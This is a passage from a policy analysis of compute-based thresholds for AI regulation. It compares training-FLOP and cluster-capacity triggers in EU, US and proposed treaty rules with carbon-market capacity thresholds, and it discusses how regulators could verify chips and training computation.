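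The trigger also does not apply to organizations that use large clusters for other work. A weather service may own thousands of fast chips and run them all day without training a general-purpose model, and a cloud company may use a huge cluster to answer customers' questions. Neither has to register as an AI developer, though a capacity trigger could cover both because of what their machines could do.

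Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, consider training computation the most suitable of the proposed measures for an initial filter, but they don't think it should determine which safeguards a developer needs. They think crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should inform the safeguards. The EU goes further by attaching a full set of duties to the presumption, but providers can contest it, which brings the EU's approach closer to what Heim and Koessler propose.

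### Computation after training

An AI system uses computation both for training and for inference, which is running the finished model. A developer can often get better results by using more inference, for example by having the model reason longer before answering, or make hundreds of attempts at a problem and pick the best. *Beyond Training* finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American one and the UK's voluntary code all do not account for inference. It suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might need only 10^24 FLOP of training in one that uses more inference.

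A threshold on training computation can easily miss the computation used to run a model. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, or two operations per parameter. If a user has it make 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, each 2,000 tokens long, the attempts take about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in total. That is less than a five-millionth of the EU threshold, yet it might be enough to solve a problem that the model fails to solve in a single attempt.

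Adding all inference to the training total would not fix this, because the total would then mostly measure popularity. Inference would equal the computation in the original training run once customers had used the model to process about 47 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot could cross the threshold by answering many harmless requests, while a more dangerous model with few users stayed below it. A better inference trigger might limit the computation spent on a single task, but someone would have to monitor individual requests, which *Beyond Training* notes would intrude on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run.

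EU law deals with part of the problem. Inference counts toward the threshold when a developer uses it to create private training data. Once a model is over the threshold, its provider must also keep assessing the risks throughout the model's life, including those that arise from new ways of using it. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, could become much more capable through better use, and its provider would have no systemic-risk duties unless the Commission intervened.

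The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a model that designs proteins and took 10^24 FLOP to train. The lower threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 would have covered ESM3 automatically. A separate threshold for a risky field is quicker to apply than a case-by-case decision, but lawmakers have to identify the field in advance.

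### A fixed number in a changing field

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 in 2026. A threshold meant to cover models with that capability would have to fall by more than 95%.

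*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computation used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that used 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would use 6.4 × 10^26 three years later, and a threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise by a factor of 64.

Progress in AI can justify either lowering or raising the threshold, depending on the rule's purpose. Officials worried that a model could help someone make a weapon need to find every model with that ability, including those that were cheap to train. Officials worried about abilities that no earlier model had should concentrate on the leading developers. The AI Act is closer to the second approach, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts that this standard changes over time,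 so the provider of an ageing model just above 10^25 FLOP can reasonably argue that its model no longer meets it.

The debate in Europe has been about raising the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Erben and colleagues have recommended 10^26 FLOP with periodic reviews. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that this makes a change easier but doesn't determine what the new threshold should be.

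*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, however, the Commission had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. In September, *Beyond Training* still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

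Raising the threshold to 10^26 would match the American state laws and exempt models such as Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption. This would be a reasonable way to keep the rule focused on the leading developers. But regulators would have to rely more on the designation power to find dangerous smaller models, and the same internal note gave low priority to further criteria for identifying systemic risk.

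## Thresholds on the capacity of a computing cluster

A company can buy enough chips for a very large training run long before it decides what to train. Executive Order 14110 therefore paired its training threshold of 10^26 operations with a capacity trigger for large computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power to the Commerce Department.

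### The American threshold of 10^20 operations per second

*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission to Commerce from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, quotes the order's definition of a cluster. The order defined it as a set of machines in a single data centre, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Reaching that capacity at 16-bit precision takes about 101,000 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so at that price the chips alone would have cost more than $3 billion.

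The networking condition works as an aggregation rule. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if one machine has a fast link to a second, and the second has a fast link to a third, all three belong to one cluster. Two halls joined only by a slow office network would count as two clusters, even in the same building.

Commerce's proposed rule of September 2024, as published in the Federal Register, would have raised the definition's networking figure to 300 Gbit/s, which would have excluded clusters with slower links. It would also have dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which would have brought in some larger groups of machines. Suppose a company has three neighbouring data centres, each capable of 4 × 10^19 operations per second. None of them meets the order's definition. Under the proposal, fast enough links between the buildings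 would have made them one cluster capable of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second.

The order did not mention sparsity, which can double a chip's advertised speed. The proposed rule measured the theoretical maximum "without sparsity", so owners would have used the lower figure. Nvidia's recent AI chips can skip some multiplications by zero if two of every four numbers in a block are zero, but developers rarely train large models this way, so the higher figure is a poor guide to training speed.

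However, the proposal did not specify a numerical precision, which matters just as much:

| How the H100's speed is quoted | Trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 | 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |

The rule's wording excludes the second and fourth rows but allows either the first or the third. The third seems the better reading because the rule refers to the theoretical maximum for AI training, and some developers train at 8 bits. An owner of 70,000 H100s would have wanted Commerce to confirm that reading before deciding whether to report.

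Companies would have emailed their notices on the 15th of January, April, July and October. An April notice would have had to include any qualifying cluster that the company planned to acquire by 15 October. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The listed topics, such as the protection of model parameters, all concerned AI models, although Commerce could have added others. A company that owned chips and rented them to developers might have had little to say about most of these topics.

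It's also unclear whether the rule would have covered the developer renting those chips. The duty applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and three months' access over the internet may not count as possession.

Commerce expected the model and cluster thresholds together to cover no more than 15 companies. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is little work for a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips, so the rule could include some owners who never trained a large model without burdening them much.

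The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, but the order was revoked three months later, so the quarterly notices never began. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no equivalent trigger, so owning a large cluster does not by itself bring a company under any of them.

### How long a cluster takes to reach a training threshold

A cluster's speed determines how soon its owner could cross a training threshold:

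time = training threshold ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

A cluster at the order's capacity threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at peak speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the run would take about 29 days. The owner could complete three such runs between quarterly notices, which is a good reason to ask for plans as well as past activity.

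Smaller clusters could also have crossed the training threshold:

| Cluster | Peak speed, FLOP/s | Days to 10^26 at peak | Days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 H100s | 10^20 | 11.6 | 29 |
| 24,400 H100s | 2.4 × 10^19 | 48 | 120 |
| 16,384 H100s, as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B | 1.6 × 10^19 | 71 | 179 |

To match the two thresholds, a regulator has to decide how long a training run the capacity threshold should allow for. If the regulator chose four months, the upper end of the usual range, and assumed 40% utilisation, the capacity threshold matching 10^26 operations would be 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The order's threshold was about four times as high, so a developer could have carried out a covered training run on a cluster that nobody had to report.

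That gap did little harm while developers reported their training runs honestly, because the training threshold still applied to those runs. It would matter if a developer did not report a run. Officials could use a list of clusters to ask what each one had been used for, but a cluster with 24,000 chips would not have been on the list.

Carbon markets count emissions by the year, so their regulators don't need to choose a maximum run length. A training run's total computation grows for as long as the run lasts, so a cluster kept below a capacity threshold can still complete a forbidden run, only more slowly.

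Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, chose their two thresholds to fit together. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100. Sixteen of them have a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s:

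10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

Scher and colleagues get the same answer by assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit training, which is twice as fast as 16-bit training. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the run would take five years.

The treaty has two lower training thresholds as well, and an unmonitored cluster could reach them much sooner:

| Training total | What the treaty would do above it | Time on 16 H100s |
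|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | require approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | ban further training of models that predate the treaty | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | ban any training run | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues accept the first of these gaps because they consider models trained with 10^22 FLOP harmless so far. The second looks more serious. Anyone can already download many capable models, and the 10^23 FLOP limit is meant to stop people from substantially improving them. Someone with 16 H100s, too few to be monitored, could exceed that limit in about 73 days. Closing this gap would require a much lower capacity threshold. Stretching the 73 days to two years would mean lowering it to one or two H100s.

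The two years needed for a training run on 16 chips may be a weaker safeguard under the treaty than they would be today. Developers now would hardly ever start such a long run, because better methods would make the model obsolete before it was finished. But the treaty would also restrict research into better methods, which might make a slow run more worthwhile.

Training is limited by memory as well as computing speed. A chip has to move numbers in and out of memory, and if memory is too slow or too small, some of the chip's computing power goes to waste. Al Ramiah and colleagues would leave memory speed and network bandwidth to secondary checks, because these measures are too complicated and variable to make a clear trigger. Scher and colleagues instead add a second trigger at 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips, the amount on 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 computes as fast as an H100 but has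 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would need monitoring even though they are only as fast as ten H100s.

### Bans and monitoring in three treaty proposals

Two other proposals for international agreements, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, also pair a training threshold with a limit on speed. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the figures:

| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
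|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring or licensing** | | | |
| Training total, FLOP | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Speed, FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | 10^17 (about 100 H100s) | 10^18 (about 1,000 H100s) |
| **Ban** | | | |
| Training total, FLOP | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| Further training of older models, FLOP | 10^23 | none | none |
| Speed, FLOP/s | none | 10^19 (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^20 (about 101,000 H100s) |

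The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would monitor large clusters but ban only training runs, the activity they consider dangerous. A company could own a million chips as long as inspectors could confirm what it did with them.

Miotti and colleagues would ban computing speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, a run would take more than three years at peak, or about eight years at 40% utilisation, to reach their training limit of 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit would therefore prevent such a run in practice, and inspectors would rarely need to measure the total computation used. But if the limit applied to whole clusters, it would also outlaw the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B, even if its owner used it for one of its many other purposes.

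Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a system at that limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days at peak, or 289 days at 40% of peak. His two bans are much more closely matched, and inspectors would need to check both. Unlike the American cluster threshold, his speed limit applies to how fast a system computes as it produces its answers. A data centre with 300,000 H100s could stay within the limit by running many separate models, each on a small share of the chips.

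### Clusters that a capacity trigger covers needlessly

Most large clusters can both train models and run them, so a capacity trigger also covers companies that only run models for customers. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s, running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B at 20% utilisation, could produce about 25 million tokens a second, or about two billion 1,000-token answers a day. A popular chatbot could use all of that capacity without its owner training any models.

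The reason for counting a hospital's spare boiler still applies to such a cluster, because the owner could stop serving customers and use the same chips for training. Networking thresholds exempt some of these companies, since training usually needs faster links between machines than running a finished model does. But many owners install fast links anyway so that they can do both.

Even El Capitan, an American supercomputer for nuclear weapons research that topped the world rankings in November 2024, would have fallen below the American threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. Its roughly 44,000 AMD chips have a combined peak of about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for every supercomputer, and also for a university department with three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building.

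The rules also count idle chips, but they differ on whether the chips must be networked. The American definition covered machines with network connections, so it would have included a cluster that was switched off but not a warehouse full of boxed chips. The draft treaty requires only that the chips be in the same place. It also treats broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. That is stricter than the Court's approach in *Apollo Tyres*, which lets a permanently disabled boiler count as zero, but a chip is easier than a boiler to repair in secret or sell for parts.

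How much a threshold matters depends on the obligations it triggers. An email every three months is a minor nuisance for a company that only serves customers. Continuous inspection is a much larger burden, which the treaty would reduce by allowing different checks at different sites and exempting activities such as medical technology. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't consider this especially onerous because cloud customers already work this way, but a laboratory with confidential data might disagree.

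### Quotas on the computing power a country could import

Governments can also apply capacity limits to whole countries. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. Close American allies could buy them fairly freely. Most other countries faced caps, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's briefing *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

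A typical country in the middle tier could import 790 million points of computing power by the end of 2027, measured by the same score as in the earlier chip controls. An H100 scores 15,824, so the quota equaled about 50,000 H100s, or half of a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster. The country could get a larger quota through an agreement with the United States, and cloud companies could get their own quotas by meeting security and reporting requirements.

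Small orders did not count towards the quota, much as boilers under 3 MW don't count towards the EU's 20 MW threshold. Each customer could buy up to 26.9 million points a year this way, equal to about 1,700 H100s. Thirty customers buying the maximum could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, more than their country's three-year quota. Chips split among thirty customers would be less useful for training a leading model than the same number in one cluster, so the exclusion was probably reasonable if the customers really were separate.

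A national quota is also much less precise than a cluster threshold. It restricts a country with 50 hospitals and universities that each want 1,800 chips, though none of them could train a frontier model quickly. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* argued that the rule would also give Google, Microsoft and Amazon a significant advantage over foreign cloud companies and endanger the business plans of data-centre owners in the middle tier.

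Two days before companies had to start complying in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. According to BTW Media's *US Withdraws Proposed Rule on AI Chip Export Controls*, the formal rescission was still only a plan on the government's regulatory agenda in 2026. The 2023 licence requirements remained in force, and guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that they apply to companies headquartered in certain countries, including China, even when those companies operate elsewhere.

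Commerce had drafted a replacement that would have required American approval for AI chip exports worldwide. The Edge Singapore carried a Bloomberg report that approval would have depended partly on how much computing power each end user wanted and partly on agreements between governments. This would have applied the capacity test to each customer rather than each country, which makes more sense if the concern is a single large training run. But *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the government withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, and a Trump administration official described the discussions as preliminary.

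### Chips, FLOP/s, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Regulators can measure a cluster's capacity in several units, and thresholds set in different units diverge as chips improve. Counting chips is simplest, but a limit of 100,000 chips allows seven times as much computing with Nvidia's B200 as with the A100 from four years earlier. The diffusion rule avoided this by counting computing power, so a country could have used its whole quota on 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 of the faster B200s.

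FLOP/s measures computing speed directly, provided the rule specifies precision and sparsity. H100-equivalents measure the same thing in a unit that is easier to picture, but the unit can be ambiguous for newer chips because manufacturers have recently improved low-precision arithmetic the most. The B300 chip in Nvidia's GB300 systems performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 15 × 10^15 at 4 bits. It therefore counts as 2.5 H100s by its 16-bit speed but 3.8 by the export score, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. The treaty's definition of an H100-equivalent gives both the 16-bit speed and the score, without addressing cases where they produce different counts. However, it uses the score to add up a cluster's capacity, which is the safer choice if developers learn to train well at 4 bits.

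Electric power is the least direct measure of computing, but a power company can meter a facility's power use without knowing anything about its chips. *How to Catch a GPU* uses a figure of about 10 MW for a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW per H100-equivalent. An H100 itself draws up to 700 W, and the rest goes to other server components, networking and cooling.

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a power limit and a speed limit drift in opposite directions. These figures are for 16-bit speed without sparsity, and include only the power of the chips themselves:

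| Nvidia chip | Peak speed, FLOP/s | Rated power | Speed of 10 MW of chips, FLOP/s | Power of a 10^20 FLOP/s cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 3.12 × 10^14 | 400 W | 7.8 × 10^18 | 128 MW |
| H100 (2022) | 9.89 × 10^14 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^19 | 71 MW |
| B200 (2024) | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1,000 W | 2.3 × 10^19 | 44 MW |

An owner who replaced A100s with B200s could do almost three times as much computing while staying below a fixed limit of 10 MW, so the power threshold has become looser. The speed threshold has become stricter because the smallest cluster above a fixed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s has shrunk from 321,000 chips using 128 MW to 44,000 chips using 44 MW, which more companies can afford. Lee's estimate of what one site could do by December 2025 implies an average speed of about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the largest sites had already passed the American threshold.

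If better training methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every eight months, a cluster of fixed speed can train a model to that capability 23 times as fast after three years. A speed limit therefore becomes less effective at preventing dangerous models, even as it becomes stricter for owners. A power limit becomes less effective because both chips and training methods improve.

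A threshold in any unit will need revision, so it matters who can change it and how quickly. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of its technical body could change the cluster threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the first members of the governing council, both agreed to keep it. Scher and colleagues already suggest that the threshold might have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 8.

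### Data-centre rules based on electric power

Some governments already set thresholds for data centres based on electric power, though for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires yearly reports from data centres whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Texas's SB 6, passed in 2025, sets special requirements for new customers that want to draw 75 megawatts or more from the grid.

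At 1 kilowatt per H100, the EU threshold corresponds to about 500 H100s, or 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is between the licensing thresholds proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. The Texas threshold corresponds to about 75,000 H100s, or 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is not far below the threshold in the American order.

These rules would be poor AI triggers by themselves, because a bank's servers can use as much electricity as a training cluster. But an AI regulator could use them to build a first list of sites, and the owners already have to do the paperwork. The regulator would then need to ask only the owners on that list what kind of chips they have.

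The regulator would also have to check what each threshold measures. The EU directive's 500-kilowatt threshold applies to the computing equipment, while a grid connection also supplies cooling and lighting. A site with 400 kilowatts of servers might draw 550 kilowatts in total and still be exempt from reporting.

The difference between electric and thermal megawatts is larger. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to standardise grid connections for customers above 20 MW. The EU ETS threshold is also 20 MW, but it measures fuel input rather than electricity. With diesel generators that are 40% efficient, a data centre that draws 20 MW would need 50 MW of thermal input to keep everything running in a power cut.

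In the other direction, 20 MW of fuel produces about 8 MW of electricity, enough for roughly 8,000 H100s. A data centre of that size with full diesel backup would be close to the carbon market's threshold but have less than a tenth of the computing power in the American cluster threshold. If its owner used batteries instead of generators, the site could have any number of chips and still not need a carbon permit. The 374 MW at Amazon's DUB 62 site is also a measure of fuel, and its generators would produce only about 150 MW of electricity. Reading the figure as electric power would overestimate their output by a factor of 2.5.

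## Checking capacity and checking use

An inspector can quickly read a boiler's rating. A factory's emissions and a data centre's chips are harder to check, and nobody outside an AI company can yet confirm how much computation it used to train a model. These differences limit a regulator's choice of trigger, because a threshold on something only the operator can see relies on the operator to report it honestly.

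### Reading a boiler's rating

An inspector checks a boiler house by comparing the permit's list of units with the nameplates and following the fuel pipes to look for unlisted units. If a boiler counts at less than its full rating, someone has to confirm that the limit keeping it below that rating is still permanent. Apart from such limits, the total stays correct until the owner changes the equipment, so visits can be years apart.

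Fuel records are an easy second check on installed capacity. Boilers with a combined rating of 18 MW can't burn more than 432 MWh in a day. If the gas meter shows 500 MWh in a day, either a rating is wrong or a unit is missing from the list. Low gas use doesn't confirm that the ratings and the list are correct, since a large boiler may have been idle.

Finding a plant that never applied for a permit takes more effort. A 2015 EU law requires national authorities to keep a register of combustion plants between 1 and 50 MW, although older plants of 5 MW or less don't have to be registered until 2029. An official can search the register for sites where the boilers have a combined capacity of more than 20 MW.

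### Measuring a plant's emissions

Checking emissions takes more work, and much of it happens before the year begins. As the European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2025) explains, each operator writes a monitoring plan that covers every fuel, the meters, the calculations and the handling of the data. The authority must approve the plan and any significant change to it, such as a new fuel or a less accurate method, so an operator can't wait until the end of the year and choose the method that gives the lowest total.

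Most operators calculate their emissions from the fuel they burn:

emissions = fuel quantity × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit of fuel energy. The oxidation factor corrects for carbon that doesn't burn, and operators may simply set it to 1. Suppose a plant burns 50 million cubic metres of natural gas, each containing 0.036 gigajoules:

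50,000,000 × 0.036 × 0.0561 × 1 ≈ 101,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide

The fuel quantity usually comes from a gas meter, which often belongs to the supplier. That is an advantage because a wrong reading costs either the supplier or the customer money. National laws on commercial measuring instruments often apply to the meter too.

For fuel that arrives in deliveries, the operator calculates the amount burned by adding the year's purchases to the opening stock, then subtracting the closing stock and any fuel passed on to others. This can be inaccurate for a site that burns little of the fuel it stores. A data centre that starts the year with 400 tonnes of diesel, buys 50 and ends with 410 has burned 40 tonnes and emitted about 127 tonnes of carbon dioxide. But a 1% error in the final tank reading would be about 4 tonnes, a tenth of the fuel burned. The rules let operators ignore the uncertainty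 in stock changes only if their tanks hold no more than 5% of a year's use.

Operators can often use published emission factors for standard fuels such as diesel, whose energy content hardly varies. Coal and waste vary more, so a large plant may have to send samples to a laboratory. An operator can also measure carbon dioxide directly in the chimney, by multiplying its concentration by the gas flow for each hour of the year. This suits an installation that burns many kinds of waste, but it is difficult at a site with many chimneys.

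The rules set accuracy levels, called tiers. For the quantity of fuel burned, the maximum uncertainty is 7.5% at tier 1, 5% at tier 2, 2.5% at tier 3 and 1.5% at tier 4. Larger emitters normally have to reach higher tiers for their main fuels:

| Plant's average annual emissions | Maximum uncertainty in fuel quantity | Example plant | Possible error | Value at 75 euros a tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
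| Under 25,000 tonnes | 7.5% | 20,000 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes | 112,500 euros |
| 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes | 1.5% | 100,000 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes | 112,500 euros |
| Over 500,000 tonnes | 1.5% | 1,000,000 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes | 1,125,000 euros |

(Plants between 25,000 and 50,000 tonnes have their own minimum tiers, which depend on the fuel.) The smallest plant in the table can use a meter five times less accurate than the middle plant's without a larger error in tonnes, so the lower standard for small plants is reasonable.

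An operator can use a lower tier if better equipment would cost more than it is worth. The European Commission gives the example of a plant that emits 120,000 tonnes a year and has to replace a meter. The better of two models costs 30,000 euros more, or 6,000 euros a year over five years. The official formula credits it with cutting the uncertainty from 2.8% to 2.5% and values each tonne at 80 euros:

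0.3% × 120,000 tonnes × 80 euros = 28,800 euros a year

The benefit exceeds the cost, so the authority can require the better meter.

After the year ends, an accredited verifier checks the emissions report against the monitoring plan. The verifier needs a high level of confidence, though not certainty, that the report contains no significant errors. The operator hires the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit that conflict, a national accreditation body supervises verifiers, and the authority can inspect the plant or spot-check reports that a verifier has already passed. Operators must keep the relevant data for ten years.

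If an operator doesn't submit an acceptable report, the authority estimates the emissions itself and takes care not to underestimate them, so missing records are unlikely to save the operator money.

### Why the EU counts megawatts when it can measure tonnes

The difficulty of measuring emissions doesn't explain the 20 MW threshold. The EU already charges thousands of plants for their measured emissions, and a year's gas bills would show that the food factory's 15 MW boiler emits about 26,000 tonnes. California uses measured emissions to decide which plants its market covers.

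A better explanation for capacity triggers is that they give stable coverage at low cost. Officials can check a rating once and rely on it until the equipment changes. An emissions trigger would require figures every year from many small plants, most of which would be below the threshold. Owners would also be less certain about their obligations from year to year.

A lack of data may help explain why the EU adopted the capacity threshold in 2003. Governments had few verified emissions figures for individual plants and had to base the first caps on estimates, while boilers already had their capacity marked on their nameplates. But the EU kept the threshold after years of verified reports, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

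### Finding and counting chips

An inspector inside a data centre can check its capacity much as one would check a boiler house. The inspector compares the servers' serial numbers and chip types with a list provided by the owner. A cluster at the revoked American threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s would have about 101,000 H100s, or roughly 12,600 eight-chip servers, but the inspector does not have to open them all. If 300 servers chosen at random match the list, the inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the list is wrong.

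The inspector also has to look at the cables if the rule covers only chips with fast connections. Knowing which buildings to visit is harder, because the list covers only the servers the owner has declared.

Building and pollution permits are a good place to start because they describe large sites before they open and often give the size of the power supply or backup generators. The permit for Amazon's DUB 62, for example, lists enough generators to produce about 150 MW. At 1 kW per chip, that could support roughly 150,000 H100s. But the permit doesn't show whether the building contains AI chips or ordinary servers, so it can show only that the site is worth an inspector's visit.

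Sales records can show who bought the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Locating the chips was harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covered sites holding only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. The catalogue includes only facilities that researchers could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to private records should be able to find more.

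About 4.5 million chips had no identified owner. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of them to China as a whole, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100, they would be enough for about ten clusters at the American threshold, though one owner is unlikely to have them all.

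A chip registry would keep these records up to date. It would list each new chip at the factory and track it through packaging and sale to the data centre that installed it. Seven of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include a registry of chip locations. A registry is practical because inspectors at a handful of factories could record nearly every new chip. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

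A registry entry can become wrong as soon as someone moves the chip. To catch this, inspectors could make repeat visits, or the chip could confirm its location by answering a coded message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip was on the wrong continent, but not which building it was in.

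Millions of chips went on sale before any registry existed, and their owners would have to declare them. Satellite images could help find the ones that owners left out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owner isn't trying to conceal them. At that size, a site needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. Smaller sites look increasingly ordinary:

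| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 100 kW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | 16 kW | probably nothing |

The 10 MW figure comes from a test of one image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample included none between those sizes, so the true detection limit could be well below 10 MW, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined owner could conceal a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

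Satellites can find 10,000 H100s, 625 times the proposed treaty limit of 16. Sixteen chips fit in two servers and use about as much electricity as two home car chargers. A government would have to rely on registries, sales records and people who report violations to enforce that limit.

The number of places to search also grows quickly as the limit falls. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for an international agency to visit them all. The estimate for sites above 100 kW was 10,000 to 30,000. Below 100 kW, a cluster's electricity use looks like that of any medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

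### Why developers report their own computation

A cluster's capacity limits how much computation its owner can do, but regulators also need to know how much a particular training run used. At present they mostly have to ask the developer, who knows how many parameters the model has, how much data it was trained on and how heavily the chips were used. The supporting records contain trade secrets, and no law gives an outside body continuous access to them.

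Gas use is easier to check than computation because the plant buys its gas from another company, which keeps its own records. A developer that trains on its own chips has no supplier whose records of the computation can be compared with its own. It does buy electricity, but the bill covers the whole site and doesn't show what the chips were calculating.

Developers that rent chips are easier to check. Cloud companies already record the type and number of chips each customer uses and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable for monitoring today. They give an upper limit on a training run. Even at full 16-bit speed, an H100 would take about 2.8 million hours to reach 10^25 FLOP:

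10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 2.8 million hours

A customer that used 2 million hours of H100 time can't have trained a model above the EU threshold on those chips, unless it used the faster 8-bit arithmetic. Under one proposal, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

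This would be a sensible early step because it needs no new hardware. But the records don't show whether a customer was training a model or running one. Each provider's records also cover only its own services, so a regulator would have to combine records from several providers to get a customer's total.

### Records kept by the chip

AI chips could count their own operations. The H100 already has performance counters that track floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use. A regulator could ask developers to submit the readings, which would be a cheap way to catch mistakes by honest companies. However, Nvidia designed the counters for finding software faults, and they can be accessed through the chip's firmware, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the readings.

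A stronger design would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. It would monitor all the instructions and data going in and out, count the operations and show damage if someone tampered with it. Nobody yet knows how much this would slow the AI chip, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classes on-chip metering as a research problem. Even with a reliable counter, a regulator would have to combine readings from thousands of chips and work out which operations belonged to which model.

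### Repeating part of the work

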